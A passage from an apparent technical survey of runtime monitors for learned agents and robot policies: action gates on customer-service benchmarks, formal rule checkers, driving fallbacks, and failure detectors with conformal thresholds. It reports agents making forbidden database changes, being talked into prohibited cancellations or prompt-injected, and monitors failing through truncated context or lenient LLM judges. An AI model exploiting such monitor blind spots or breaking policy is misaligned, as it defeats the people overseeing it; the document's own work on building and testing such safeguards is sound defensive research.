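In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's actions and can only intervene by halting it. Leaving aside limits on what it can observe and compute, such a monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties, which are rules that something never happens. For example, an agent that breaks the rule "never cancel a non-refundable booking" does so at an identifiable step, so the monitor can prevent the violation by halting it just before that step. The monitor can't enforce "every refund eventually gets an entry in the accounts", which is not a safety property, because an agent that has issued a refund but not yet recorded it may still comply, and halting it then guarantees that it won't.

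Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Edit Automata* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more policies if it may also insert or suppress actions. Such a monitor could hold back the refund until the agent submits the accounting entry, then release both. A gate that rejects an action and lets the agent continue suppresses that action, and a fallback also inserts a replacement. Holding an action back works for a database but not in traffic, where the car keeps moving while the monitor waits.

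Blocking or replacing actions doesn't make the agent competent. To guarantee that the agent completes a customer's valid request, a monitor would have to know how to complete it, which would make the base policy unnecessary.

### A cloned driver with a fallback

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) is an early example from city driving. The researchers trained a neural network planner purely by imitation, on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The planner takes in the positions of nearby road users, a detailed map, the traffic lights and the intended route. It outputs a trajectory, which lists where the car should be and how it should be moving at each of the next several moments. During training, they also shifted the car away from its recorded positions so that the network would learn to steer back.

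A rule-based layer then handles each trajectory as follows:

1. It checks that the car can physically follow the trajectory, by comparing quantities such as acceleration and curvature with limits from vehicle tests.
2. It checks for traffic violations: running a stop sign or red light, failing to give way, or leaving the drivable surface.
3. It compares each planned position with the predicted positions of other road users, and also checks the gap and the time to collision.
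4. If the trajectory passes, the car executes it.
5. If it fails, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane while keeping speed, keeping distance or making an emergency stop. It applies the same checks to these and executes the acceptable one closest to the planner's proposal.

Choosing the closest alternative should also reduce compounding error. The planner resumes from wherever the fallback leaves the car, and a small correction is less likely to leave it in a situation the human demonstrations don't cover.

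Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of held-out recordings, split into 25-second scenes. The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Planner alone | Planner with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95%, from one every 11 miles to one every 217. The reduction is more informative than the rates themselves, which aren't good estimates for real streets because the researchers counted any approach within 5 cm as a collision, and the simulated road users could change speed but not swerve. But the car also became more passive, which the researchers define as falling behind the recorded human driver while going much slower.

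Adding training data reduced collisions less effectively than the rules did. Collisions fell only slowly as the researchers increased the training set from 5 to 300 hours. With the rule-based fallback, collisions stayed near zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours.

The interventions also exposed specific errors in the clone. It cut corners too tightly and treated large vehicles as if they were the size of a car. Near traffic lights it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic, which the right-of-way rule caught. Vitelli and colleagues attribute this failure to the artificial shifts they had added during training to reduce compounding error.

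The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time on more than 150 miles of public roads in San Francisco, with human safety drivers on board. This figure includes any false alarms, which the researchers did not count separately, so it is not the planner's error rate.

In one simulated failure that the layer missed, the planner had brought the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic, and no rule limited how close it could get. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not keep a comfortable distance from it. Each earlier plan had passed the layer's checks, so a gate that checks only the current plan can let the car into a position from which no good plan remains. Preventing this would require a limit on how close the car can get to the line, or a check that a safe alternative will still exist if other drivers behave unexpectedly.

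Developers still combine learned planners with separate checks. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Waymo does this in its driverless taxis, where a validation layer in the car checks the trajectories a learned model generates. Waymo also uses a model called the Critic to find examples of poor driving, which engineers use to improve the driving system, but only the validation layer can stop an action before it runs. Waymo's account doesn't include a controlled comparison, so it has no figures comparable to those in the table. Other researchers train driving planners to revise their own proposed actions.

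### Silent violations by software agents

The expense-claims website shows a warning box after a wrong entry, but many tools give no warning. An airline's cancellation function may check only that the booking exists and then cancel it, even if this breaks the airline's policy, which is in a document that the agent has to follow.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this problem on τ²-bench, a 2025 benchmark in which a language-model agent serves simulated customers by reading and changing a database. The main agent was gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, like most language models in the rest of this section. In 78% of the failures observed on the airline tasks, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

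One of the tasks has a customer who gives the agent false information, including a false time, to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. With a gate in place, the cancellation proceeds like this:

1. The agent accepts the customer's account and proposes a call to the cancellation tool, with the booking's identifier.
2. The system intercepts the call before the tool receives it.
3. The gate looks up the booking in the database and checks the fare type, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown any part of the trip.
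4. The booking meets none of the conditions for cancellation, so the gate rejects the call. The database stays as it was.
5. The agent receives the reason for the rejection in place of the tool's usual result.
6. The agent makes a new plan, which should now be to refuse the request.

The gate works here because it does not depend on what the customer said. Across several models and settings, agents with gates solved this task in all 16 attempts, and agents without them solved it in at most one of 16.

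The full set of gates used four rules to block ineligible cancellations, changes to the number of passengers, baggage updates that broke the allowance rules, and changes to any record the agent had not yet read. Over 50 airline tasks with five attempts each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2. A second experiment, with different random seeds and 15 attempts per task, gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with its chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task rising from 8% to 26%.

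If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in tasks where they rejected something. It did. On the 26 tasks where a gate fired at least once, success rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could easily be chance. Weighted by the number of tasks, these give the overall gain:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 = 12.4 points.

The replication excludes lucky seeds as the explanation, but it used the same 50 tasks. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules from the airline policy and never tested them on held-out tasks, so they may have partly fitted the rules to this benchmark.

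### Which gates were worth having

Reddy and colleagues checked each gate by comparing its rejections with the correct solution to the task. A rejection counted as correct if the solution avoided the blocked change. They included a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, that was not in the main set. The last column gives the change in success, in percentage points, when they removed one gate from the five.

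| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate rejected 40 legitimate updates and stopped only two bad ones. Its code behaved the same way every time, but it encoded the rule badly.

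Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the benefit to the cancellation gate. The gate's perfect precision supports this, but the removal test supports it only weakly, because removing the gate lowered the score by 2 points, while the main set had gained 12. Removing the passenger-count gate improved results, even though that gate had never blocked a legitimate change. Some of these differences are probably noise.

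The same four gates also helped a newer model, though the evidence is weaker. With gpt-5.2, from late 2025, they raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and nobody has replicated the result. The gates fired in 43 of 250 attempts, so the stronger model still proposed forbidden changes fairly often. On three of the tasks where they fired, the model did worse with the gates than without them.

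Gates helped only where the tools allowed violations. The tools in τ²-bench's retail tasks already reject many forbidden changes, and adding gates there lowered successes from 40 to 37 out of 64 attempts, partly because a programming error blocked corrected retries. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, a gate that checked whether calls were well formed was never triggered in 200 tasks. Gains also depended on the choice of tasks, with a gain of 30 points instead of 12 on eight airline tasks selected for being prone to violations.

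### When the gate is another language model

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, also tested gates on τ²-bench and found no significant effect. The agents were gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, both from 2025. Im counts a change as forbidden when the task's correct solution contains no changes. Without gates, the agents made a forbidden change in 58 of 300 airline runs (19.3%) and 2 of 240 retail runs (0.8%).

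With the strictest gates, the number of airline runs with a forbidden change stayed at 27 out of 150 for gpt-4.1 and fell from 31 to 24 for gpt-4.1-mini (p = 0.12). In retail, gpt-4.1 tended to do worse with gates. In 17 pairs of runs, only the run without gates was right about whether to make a change, while in four pairs only the run with gates was. That difference is not significant after correction for the eight tests Im ran.

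The two studies used the word "gate" for quite different things:

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| What decides | Program code | gpt-4.1-mini |
| What it reads | The database and the proposed call | The policy and a shortened conversation |
| After a rejection | The agent receives the reason and continues | Up to two corrections, then the strictest version ends the run |
| Agents | gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5.2 | gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-4.1 |
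| Attempts per task and condition | 5, then 15 for gpt-4o-mini | 3 |
| Main measure | Correct final database | Whether the agent made a change when it should have |

Im traced two of the retail failures to the gate receiving only part of the conversation. The system cut each message to its first 800 characters. In one run, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool's output, so the gate repeatedly rejected a legitimate change because nothing it received confirmed the status. In another, the conversation was so long that the system kept only the last eight messages. This removed the step where the customer proved their identity, so the gate rejected valid requests for lack of authentication. The 800-character limit cut off 59% of retail outputs, compared with 27.5% of airline outputs.

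Missing text explains false alarms, but it doesn't directly explain why forbidden airline changes continued. In the strictest version, a change could run only if the gate approved it, so unless the system malfunctioned, the gate must have approved the forbidden changes in all 51 of those airline runs. False acceptance seems to have been at least as serious a problem as the rejections that Im examined.

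The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect, and a fall from 31 to 24 would matter to an airline. Neither team ran both kinds of gate on the same agent, so the cause of the disagreement is unproven. The most likely explanation is that code can read the necessary facts from the database, but those facts are often missing from the part of the conversation that a language model reads.

### Why a transcript can hide the damage

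Im's comparison of evaluators, which applied several methods to all 2,160 runs, supports the same conclusion. The benchmark scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one. Another method uses a language-model judge, which reads the transcript and passes or fails the run. Companies often use such a judge when they have no correct answer to compare with. The judge in the study, gpt-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's score on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark failed.

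Two people then labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any automatic verdict, and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The judge passed all 11. It still passed them all when given the airline's policy, and caught at most one when given the full transcript. A stronger 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered entirely correct.

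A trivial check, which compares whether the database changed with whether the task called for a change, also caught all 11. This result is nearly circular, because Im selected the 11 cases partly by whether an unexpected change had occurred. The annotators found 53 runs in which the decision to change or not change the database was wrong, and the check caught 24 of them. Most of the runs it missed involved an expected change with the wrong content or timing.

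The annotators often disagreed about whether a run had broken the policy, so the labels for that question are less reliable. Their agreement was only modestly better than chance (Cohen's κ of 0.31), even after they had met to align their criteria.

### Rules about the order of actions

The rules so far examine only the proposed action and the current state. Other policies also depend on earlier steps. For example, a retail agent must identify a customer before opening an order, so a request for order details may breach the customer's privacy if the agent makes it too early.

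*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that lets developers write such rules in a small formal language. One rule allows the agent to open an order only if an earlier call successfully looked up the user by email and that user owns the order. For each proposed call, a logic solver checks whether the calls so far, together with the new one, could still be part of a run that satisfies every rule. If they couldn't, Agent-C rejects the call.

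Agent-C then looks for a replacement. With open-weight models, it can go back to the point in the generated text where the violation arose and sample differently, for instance changing a single argument. With commercial models, whose developers don't expose all the necessary probabilities, it queries the model again.

The language also allows rules about the future, such as "after a refund, record it". The solver can't force the agent to make the later call. It allows the refund only if the agent could still record it afterward, and the run can't end normally until the refund is recorded. If the agent never records it, the run ends in an error with the refund already paid. We would expect this limitation from Schneider's analysis.

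Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the 2024 predecessor of τ²-bench. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed while following every rule.

| Agent (2025) | Retail, alone | Retail, with Agent-C | Airline, alone | Airline, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5 | 53.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 42.0 | 43.5 |

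With Agent-C, every agent followed the rules in 100% of runs because no call could run unless it satisfied them. This result covers only the rules the researchers encoded. The completion rates are better evidence of usefulness, although they give an unrestricted agent no credit for finishing a task if it broke a rule along the way.

Preventing violations only slightly raised the completion rate of the strongest models. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke at least one rule in 30% of airline runs. Agent-C eliminated those violations, but the completion rate rose by only 1.5 points. Agent-C made a larger difference against malicious customers. On 17 retail tasks designed to elicit harmful actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried them out 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

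The checks also took time. Qwen3-32B needed 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without it.

### Giving the reason for a rejection

After a gate blocks an action, the agent still has to find a better one. On one airline task, the gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their gates both block the action and explain why, so they can't tell how much the blocking and the explanation each contributed.

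An experiment in *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the two. It used Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks in which attackers try to manipulate an agent, for example by adding malicious instructions to its input. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. Each row of the table shows a different response to the same kind of detected violation, with results in percent.

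| Response | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0 | 0 |
| Block the action | 0 | 38.1 |
| Withhold only the offending tool call | 0 | 44.6 |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9 | 62.1 |
| Explain, and also withhold the tool call | 0 | 63.3 |

Adding an explanation to the block raised completion by almost 19 points. About two-thirds of that gain came from one of the four attack types, where the malicious instruction is in the user's own request. When the agent got an explanation but no block, some attacks still succeeded. These are deliberate attacks, so the numbers may not apply to an agent's own mistakes.

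Telling an agent the rule beforehand can be even less effective. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent using DeepSeek-V4-flash, a 2026 language model, in text-based simulations. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, the agent must select the thermometer before the object it will measure, and the wrong order can end the run. With the correct rules in its prompt, the agent broke at least one in 70% of runs, the same rate as without them. When the system turned the same rules into gates, violations fell to zero and the average score rose by about 10 points. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, violations fell from 40% to 1% and the score rose by 8 points.

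Zhao and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that blocked actions, so the near-zero violation rates are unsurprising. The higher scores are independent evidence that the rules helped. In a further ScienceWorld test with gpt-4.1-mini, combining blocking and explaining produced the largest improvement.

### Who writes the rules

Engineers wrote the rules in SafetyNet and the airline gates by hand. Writing rules by hand is practical when a policy is short and every condition can be checked against the database. It is harder when a rule requires judgement, such as whether a customer has a good reason for a late claim. Even a simple rule works only if the gate can read the data it needs, such as a receipt's currency.

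Language models can draft the rules. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy and had it write the formal version. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, both the model-written and hand-written rules gave full compliance and 42.1% of tasks completed, though the model-written version contained some redundant checks. This is one test on a policy that was already clear and complete.

VeriGuard adds a formal proof. A language model turns a request such as "the agent may not email outsiders" into a Python function and two sets of conditions, one that must hold before the function runs and one that must hold after. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or resolves them itself if no user is available, and then runs automatically generated tests. Next, a program verifier tries to prove that whenever the first set of conditions holds, the function's result satisfies the second. If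 the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its code.

The proof establishes only that the code matches the formal conditions. Miculicich and colleagues say users must check for themselves whether those conditions match what they meant. When the agent runs, a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text, and this step is also unproven. If the model omits one of the email's recipients, a correct function can approve a forbidden message.

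On Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on the Gemini agent from 51.9% to zero. A plain language-model guard given the same information also reached zero, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks with that guard, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof. These results therefore don't show that the proof stopped any attacks, though it may matter in rarer cases that the tests missed.

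MetaAct instead derives rules from failed runs. A language model compares failures with successes and fills in one of six templates, such as "do A once before B" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing". Fixed software turns the completed template into a gate and replays old runs through it. The system accepts the gate only if it would have intervened in at least 30% of the failed runs and blocked no more than 10% of the actions in successful ones. It also limits how many useful actions the gate may block overall.

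Learning the rules requires successful runs as well as failed ones. When Zhao and colleagues first used only failed runs from WebShop, the resulting gate wrongly interfered with 61.4% of successful runs. With both kinds of runs, the learned rules scored higher than hand-written ones in ScienceWorld (62.1 against 55.3) and slightly lower in WebShop (62.1 against 63.6).

Rules learned this way cover only mistakes that have already happened and that fit a template. Letting the agent ruin an experiment first is acceptable in a simulated laboratory, but an airline or a car maker would need to collect failures in simulation or write the most important rules before the agent starts work.

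## Detecting during a run that the agent is failing

A gate can stop only the mistakes that someone has written a rule for. A runtime failure detector is meant to catch unanticipated problems too, such as a rope that bends differently from the one in the demonstrations. It computes a score at every step of a run and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, ideally while there is still time to intervene.

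Engineers usually have to build failure detectors for robots without examples of failure, because failed runs can damage equipment and vary too much to collect in full. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows one policy failing to put a square on a peg in several ways: dropping it early, dropping it late, leaving it tilted and never picking it up. Engineers therefore train detectors on successful runs and measure things that tend to accompany failure, such as how unfamiliar the current observation is, how scattered or inconsistent the proposed actions are, and whether the task is progressing.

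### Unfamiliar observations and scattered actions

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) built a detector called FIPER that combines measures of unfamiliarity and scatter. They tested it on diffusion and flow-matching policies, both of which turn random noise into movements and were trained by imitation alone.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity by random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. Engineers give one network random weights and freeze it. They then train the other to reproduce the frozen network's outputs on observations from successful runs. The score for an observation O is the distance between the two outputs:

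unfamiliarity = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖,

where g is the frozen network and f the trained one. The outputs of g mean nothing in themselves. But f has learned to match them only on observations like those in its training data, so the distance tends to grow on anything else. Both networks take their input from the policy's own image encoder, so the score reflects changes that reach the policy.

To measure scatter, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks from the policy and estimates their entropy. Variance would be misleading. Suppose four of eight sampled hand positions are 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and four are 10 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 10 cm, even though the policy has found two good routes. If the eight positions are instead spread evenly, 1 cm apart, the standard deviation is only 2.3 cm, even though no clear plan stands out. Entropy is higher for the even spread. If the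 positions are sorted into 1 cm bins and p is the share of samples in each bin, the entropy, −Σ p log p, is 0.69 for the two routes and 2.08 for the even spread.

At each decision, FIPER then works as follows:

1. It computes the unfamiliarity of the latest observation.
2. It computes the entropy of the sampled positions at each future step of the chunk and adds these up.
3. It sums each score over a sliding window of recent decisions, so that one odd camera frame has little effect.
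4. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

Requiring both scores to trigger the alarm makes sense because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and its actions can scatter briefly during a successful run. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger the alarm and used their most sensitive thresholds, FIPER caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs.

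### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold using successful runs alone. Engineers record the highest score that each of n successful runs reached and sort these n values from smallest to largest. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, a detector for language-model agents, give the usual rule. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest value, where

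k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 50 runs and a 10% target, 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score.

The highest score of a new successful run, produced under the same conditions, is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. This result does not depend on how the scores are distributed.

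The 9.8% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. For a particular set of 50, the true false-alarm rate varies around that average with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so a rate of 6% or 14% would not be unusual. Very small sets can't support strict targets. With ten runs, a new successful run scores higher than all of them one time in eleven, so no threshold within the range of observed scores can guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate.

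The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that scored each run with a random number would meet the same guarantee but catch only about 10% of failures. To limit missed failures as well, engineers would need to calibrate on failed runs that resemble future failures.

FIPER's scores usually start low and rise during a run, so Römer and colleagues also tried thresholds that change over time. One is a band around the average score of successful runs, wide enough to keep the guarantee for the whole run. Another uses a separate quantile at each time step. This is more sensitive but has no guarantee, because the small chance of crossing the threshold at each step adds up over the run.

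| FIPER's threshold | Guarantee on false alarms | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quantile at each step | No | 91% | 35% | 30% of the episode |
| Band over the whole run | Yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| One constant value | Yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |

These are averages over five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking them, pushing a T-shaped object, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The times are for correctly flagged failures, as a share of the longest allowed episode. The headline results use the quantile without the guarantee. With the guarantee, balanced accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting to 96% for the chair. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing would score 50%. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results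 across these same tasks, so all the methods would probably do somewhat worse on a new one.

### When conditions change

The band raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs, averaged over target rates between 1% and 10%. The excess doesn't contradict the proof, because the tests didn't meet its conditions. The proof holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the tests also included blocks of different sizes, new target locations and ropes in new starting positions. The researchers also trained the unfamiliarity score on the same runs they used for calibration, which breaks another condition of the proof.

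Xu and colleagues found a much larger effect with their system, FAIL-Detect, whose base policies were also diffusion and flow-matching models trained by imitation. On a two-armed robot, they calibrated the thresholds under ordinary conditions and then changed the scene. One task began with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, and another used a green towel when the demonstrations had only white and grey ones. Most of the scores they tested then produced many more false alarms, in some cases flagging nearly every successful run.

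Calibrating on successful runs from the changed scene helped, but this requires collecting such runs in each new setting first. In simulation, thresholds set under ordinary conditions still worked after the researchers moved the camera up 10 cm during the run. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the successful runs flagged on the real robot were poor anyway, with slow or jerky movements.

FAIL-Detect can use any of several scores. The most consistent one, logpZO, uses a model trained to turn ordinary observations into Gaussian noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up far from the centre of that noise, and the score is the squared distance from the centre. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. An engineer who had to choose one score in advance would do no better, and probably worse.

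Alarms from the better scores usually came before a successful run would have finished. This is a modest standard, since the mistake may already have happened by then. In one example, the score crossed the threshold as the square slipped from the gripper, too late to prevent the drop but early enough to stop the robot from carrying on without the square.

### Unfamiliar but succeeding, familiar but failing

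A policy can succeed in unfamiliar situations and fail in familiar ones. Agia's 2026 dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, which builds on his 2024 work with colleagues, shows how badly a detector can confuse unfamiliarity with failure. In simulation, a diffusion policy trained by imitation controlled two mobile robots that had to close a box. It succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar dimensions.

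Agia tested three detectors that measure how far an image's encoding is from the encodings of images from earlier successful runs. They flagged at most 5% of successful runs with familiar boxes, but every run with unfamiliar boxes, successful or not. The detectors were responding to the new boxes, so an operator couldn't use their flags to judge whether the policy could close them.

Agia's own score, STAC, measures whether the policy keeps changing its plan. A policy that predicts eight movements and executes four will predict the last four again at its next decision. STAC samples many predictions at both decisions, measures the statistical distance between the two sets over the overlapping movements, and sums these distances over the run. On the unfamiliar boxes, the best version caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 7% of successes.

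But a policy can also fail while sticking to its plan, by placing an object in the wrong spot or stalling. The robot that hovered over a table leg in Zeng and colleagues' experiments may have failed this way. In tests where the policy mostly failed by not making progress, STAC caught only 44% of failures.

For these cases Agia added a progress check. A general-purpose vision-language model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the run as fine or failing. When GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, received a single image instead of video, it flagged every run in the box task. Sentinel, which combines the progress check with STAC, raised the share of progress failures caught from 44% to 93% and increased false alarms by 7%.

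The progress check is slow because GPT-4o takes 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia argues that this is acceptable because a stalled robot is less urgent than an erratic one, which STAC can catch sooner. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successes. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 69%.

Other teams got worse results from STAC than Agia, who reports balanced accuracy above 90% on pushing a T-shaped object. Römer and colleagues found 71% on a version of the task that reused some of Agia's data. Xu and colleagues found that STAC usually raised alarms only after a successful run would have finished. It also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, because it needed 256 sampled chunks.

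Part of the disagreement may come from how the scores are combined. Agia's method sums them over the whole run, so the total grows with the run's length, and failed runs tend to last longer. When Römer and colleagues compared this running total with a sliding window, the total was often more accurate but raised alarms much later. They conclude that the running total detects many failures mainly because those runs take so long. A timer could therefore provide some of the same benefit.

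### Alarms for language-model agents

Failed runs of software agents are much easier to collect than failures that break physical objects, so detectors for these agents can be trained on them. Huang and colleagues trained PrefixGuard on recorded runs from 17 agent programs and 39 language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. Most such models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

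PrefixGuard trains on runs labeled only by whether they succeeded in the end. It converts each step into a record of the action, the tool, its arguments and the result, then counts the words and word pairs in that record. A small neural network represents the step as a mixture of 16 or 32 learned event types. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the events so far, then estimates the risk of failure. Conformal calibration on successful runs sets the alarm threshold, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

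Engineers also have to choose how far ahead the detector should predict. With a horizon of three steps, the training labels mark only the end of a failed run and the three steps before it as risky, whereas with no limit they mark the entire run.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of failed run left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 3 steps | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
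| | No limit | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| | No limit | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 3 steps | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| | No limit | 69.6% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |
| | No limit | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.3% |

The last column is an average over all failed runs, with a missed failure counting as zero. On τ²-bench, the short horizon catches almost all failures, but the average warning covers only the last sixth of the run. In one τ²-bench run, an agent trying to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone kept repeating repairs while leaving the phone on the slow 2G network. The alarm came at step 13, and the run failed at step 20.

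Methods that learn only from successful runs, as FIPER does, gave much less warning here. DeepLog and LogBERT, two older detectors of unusual software logs, caught between 8% and 56% of failures, depending on the benchmark. A simpler statistical method caught all the failures on three benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left. Prompting a large 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to estimate the risk of failure within three steps also worked poorly, and on SkillsBench it ranked risky moments about as well as chance.

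Every task in PrefixGuard's test data also appeared in its training data, in other runs, so the detector may partly have learned which tasks agents usually fail. Huang and colleagues have not measured its performance on new tasks or new agents.

Marking a whole failed run as risky mislabels the good steps before the mistake. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) addresses this for web agents by splitting each failed run at the first critical error that the agent never corrects. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to teams of language-model agents working on mathematics, coding and general research tasks. It labels the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

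Some of their labelled failures came from inserting an error into a successful run and letting the agents continue. For natural failures, several language-model judges had to agree on the decisive step. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to decide after every step whether to continue or halt. The training included pairs of recordings that differed only by the decisive step. The correct answer was "continue" before that step and "alarm" after it.

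AgentForesight's trained auditor identified the exact decisive step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised a false alarm in 43.2% of successful ones. On a separate set of failed runs, the trained auditor identified the exact step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1.

The low false-alarm rate may not hold in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues kept a successful run only if it had no invalid tool calls and a language-model judge found every step consistent with its goal. Ordinary successful runs are messier, and an agent that makes a mistake and then fixes it could easily trigger the alarm. The separate test set can't settle this because it contains no successful runs.

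### What happens after an alarm

An alarm can stop the run, call a person or hand control to a fallback. Stopping is simplest, but a robot may be holding something over a table edge, or a software agent may have changed only one of two records that must match. A person can handle such cases if the alarm comes early enough and indicates roughly what is wrong. AgentForesight outputs its estimate of which step and which agent are responsible. PrefixGuard builds a small state diagram from its event types, which lets an operator see where a failing run diverged from a successful one. A fallback can act faster than a person, but it must be able to handle the state the base policy leaves.

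The response determines whether a detector raises or lowers task success. Take a policy that succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, and suppose FIPER's average rates apply to it:

| | No detector | Sensitive quantile | Guaranteed band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms on runs that would fail | 0 | 18 | 14 |
| Alarms on runs that would succeed | 0 | 28 | 13 |
| Successes if every alarm ends the run | 80 | 52 | 67 |
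| Successes if a helper completes 90% of flagged runs | 80 | 94 | 92 |

If alarms end the run, both settings reduce the number of completed tasks, though stopping may still be worth it where a failure is dangerous. If a helper takes over the flagged runs instead, it has to complete at least 61% of them with the sensitive setting, or 47% with the band, to match the number of tasks completed without alarms. The sensitive setting also calls the helper 46 times, compared with 27 for the band.

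These success counts are calculated rather than measured. Römer and colleagues mention intervention, safe fallbacks and requests for new demonstrations as possible responses, but tested none of them. Huang and colleagues also leave it to future experiments to show whether correcting the problems PrefixGuard finds would improve results.

The SafetyNet and VeriGuard experiments measured results after the response, but explicit rules triggered those responses. Learned alarms are harder to act on because a high unfamiliarity score doesn't show which action was wrong or what to do instead.

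## Agents that correct their own mistakes

When the expenses website shows a warning box after a wrong entry, the agent can often correct the entry without any alarm, helper or fallback. It has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake and find a better action. It may fail by ignoring the warning, by concluding that the amount is wrong when the mistake is in the currency, or by replacing one wrong currency with another.

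Its chances depend partly on what it knows now that it didn't know when it made the mistake:

| Situation | New information for noticing | For locating | For fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model rereads its own answer | None | None | None |
| A website shows a warning | The warning | Sometimes the name of the field | Sometimes the permitted values |
| A program fails a test | The failure | Often the line that failed | Usually the expected output |
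| A critic predicts a collision | The prediction | The action it rejected | The actions it has already rejected |

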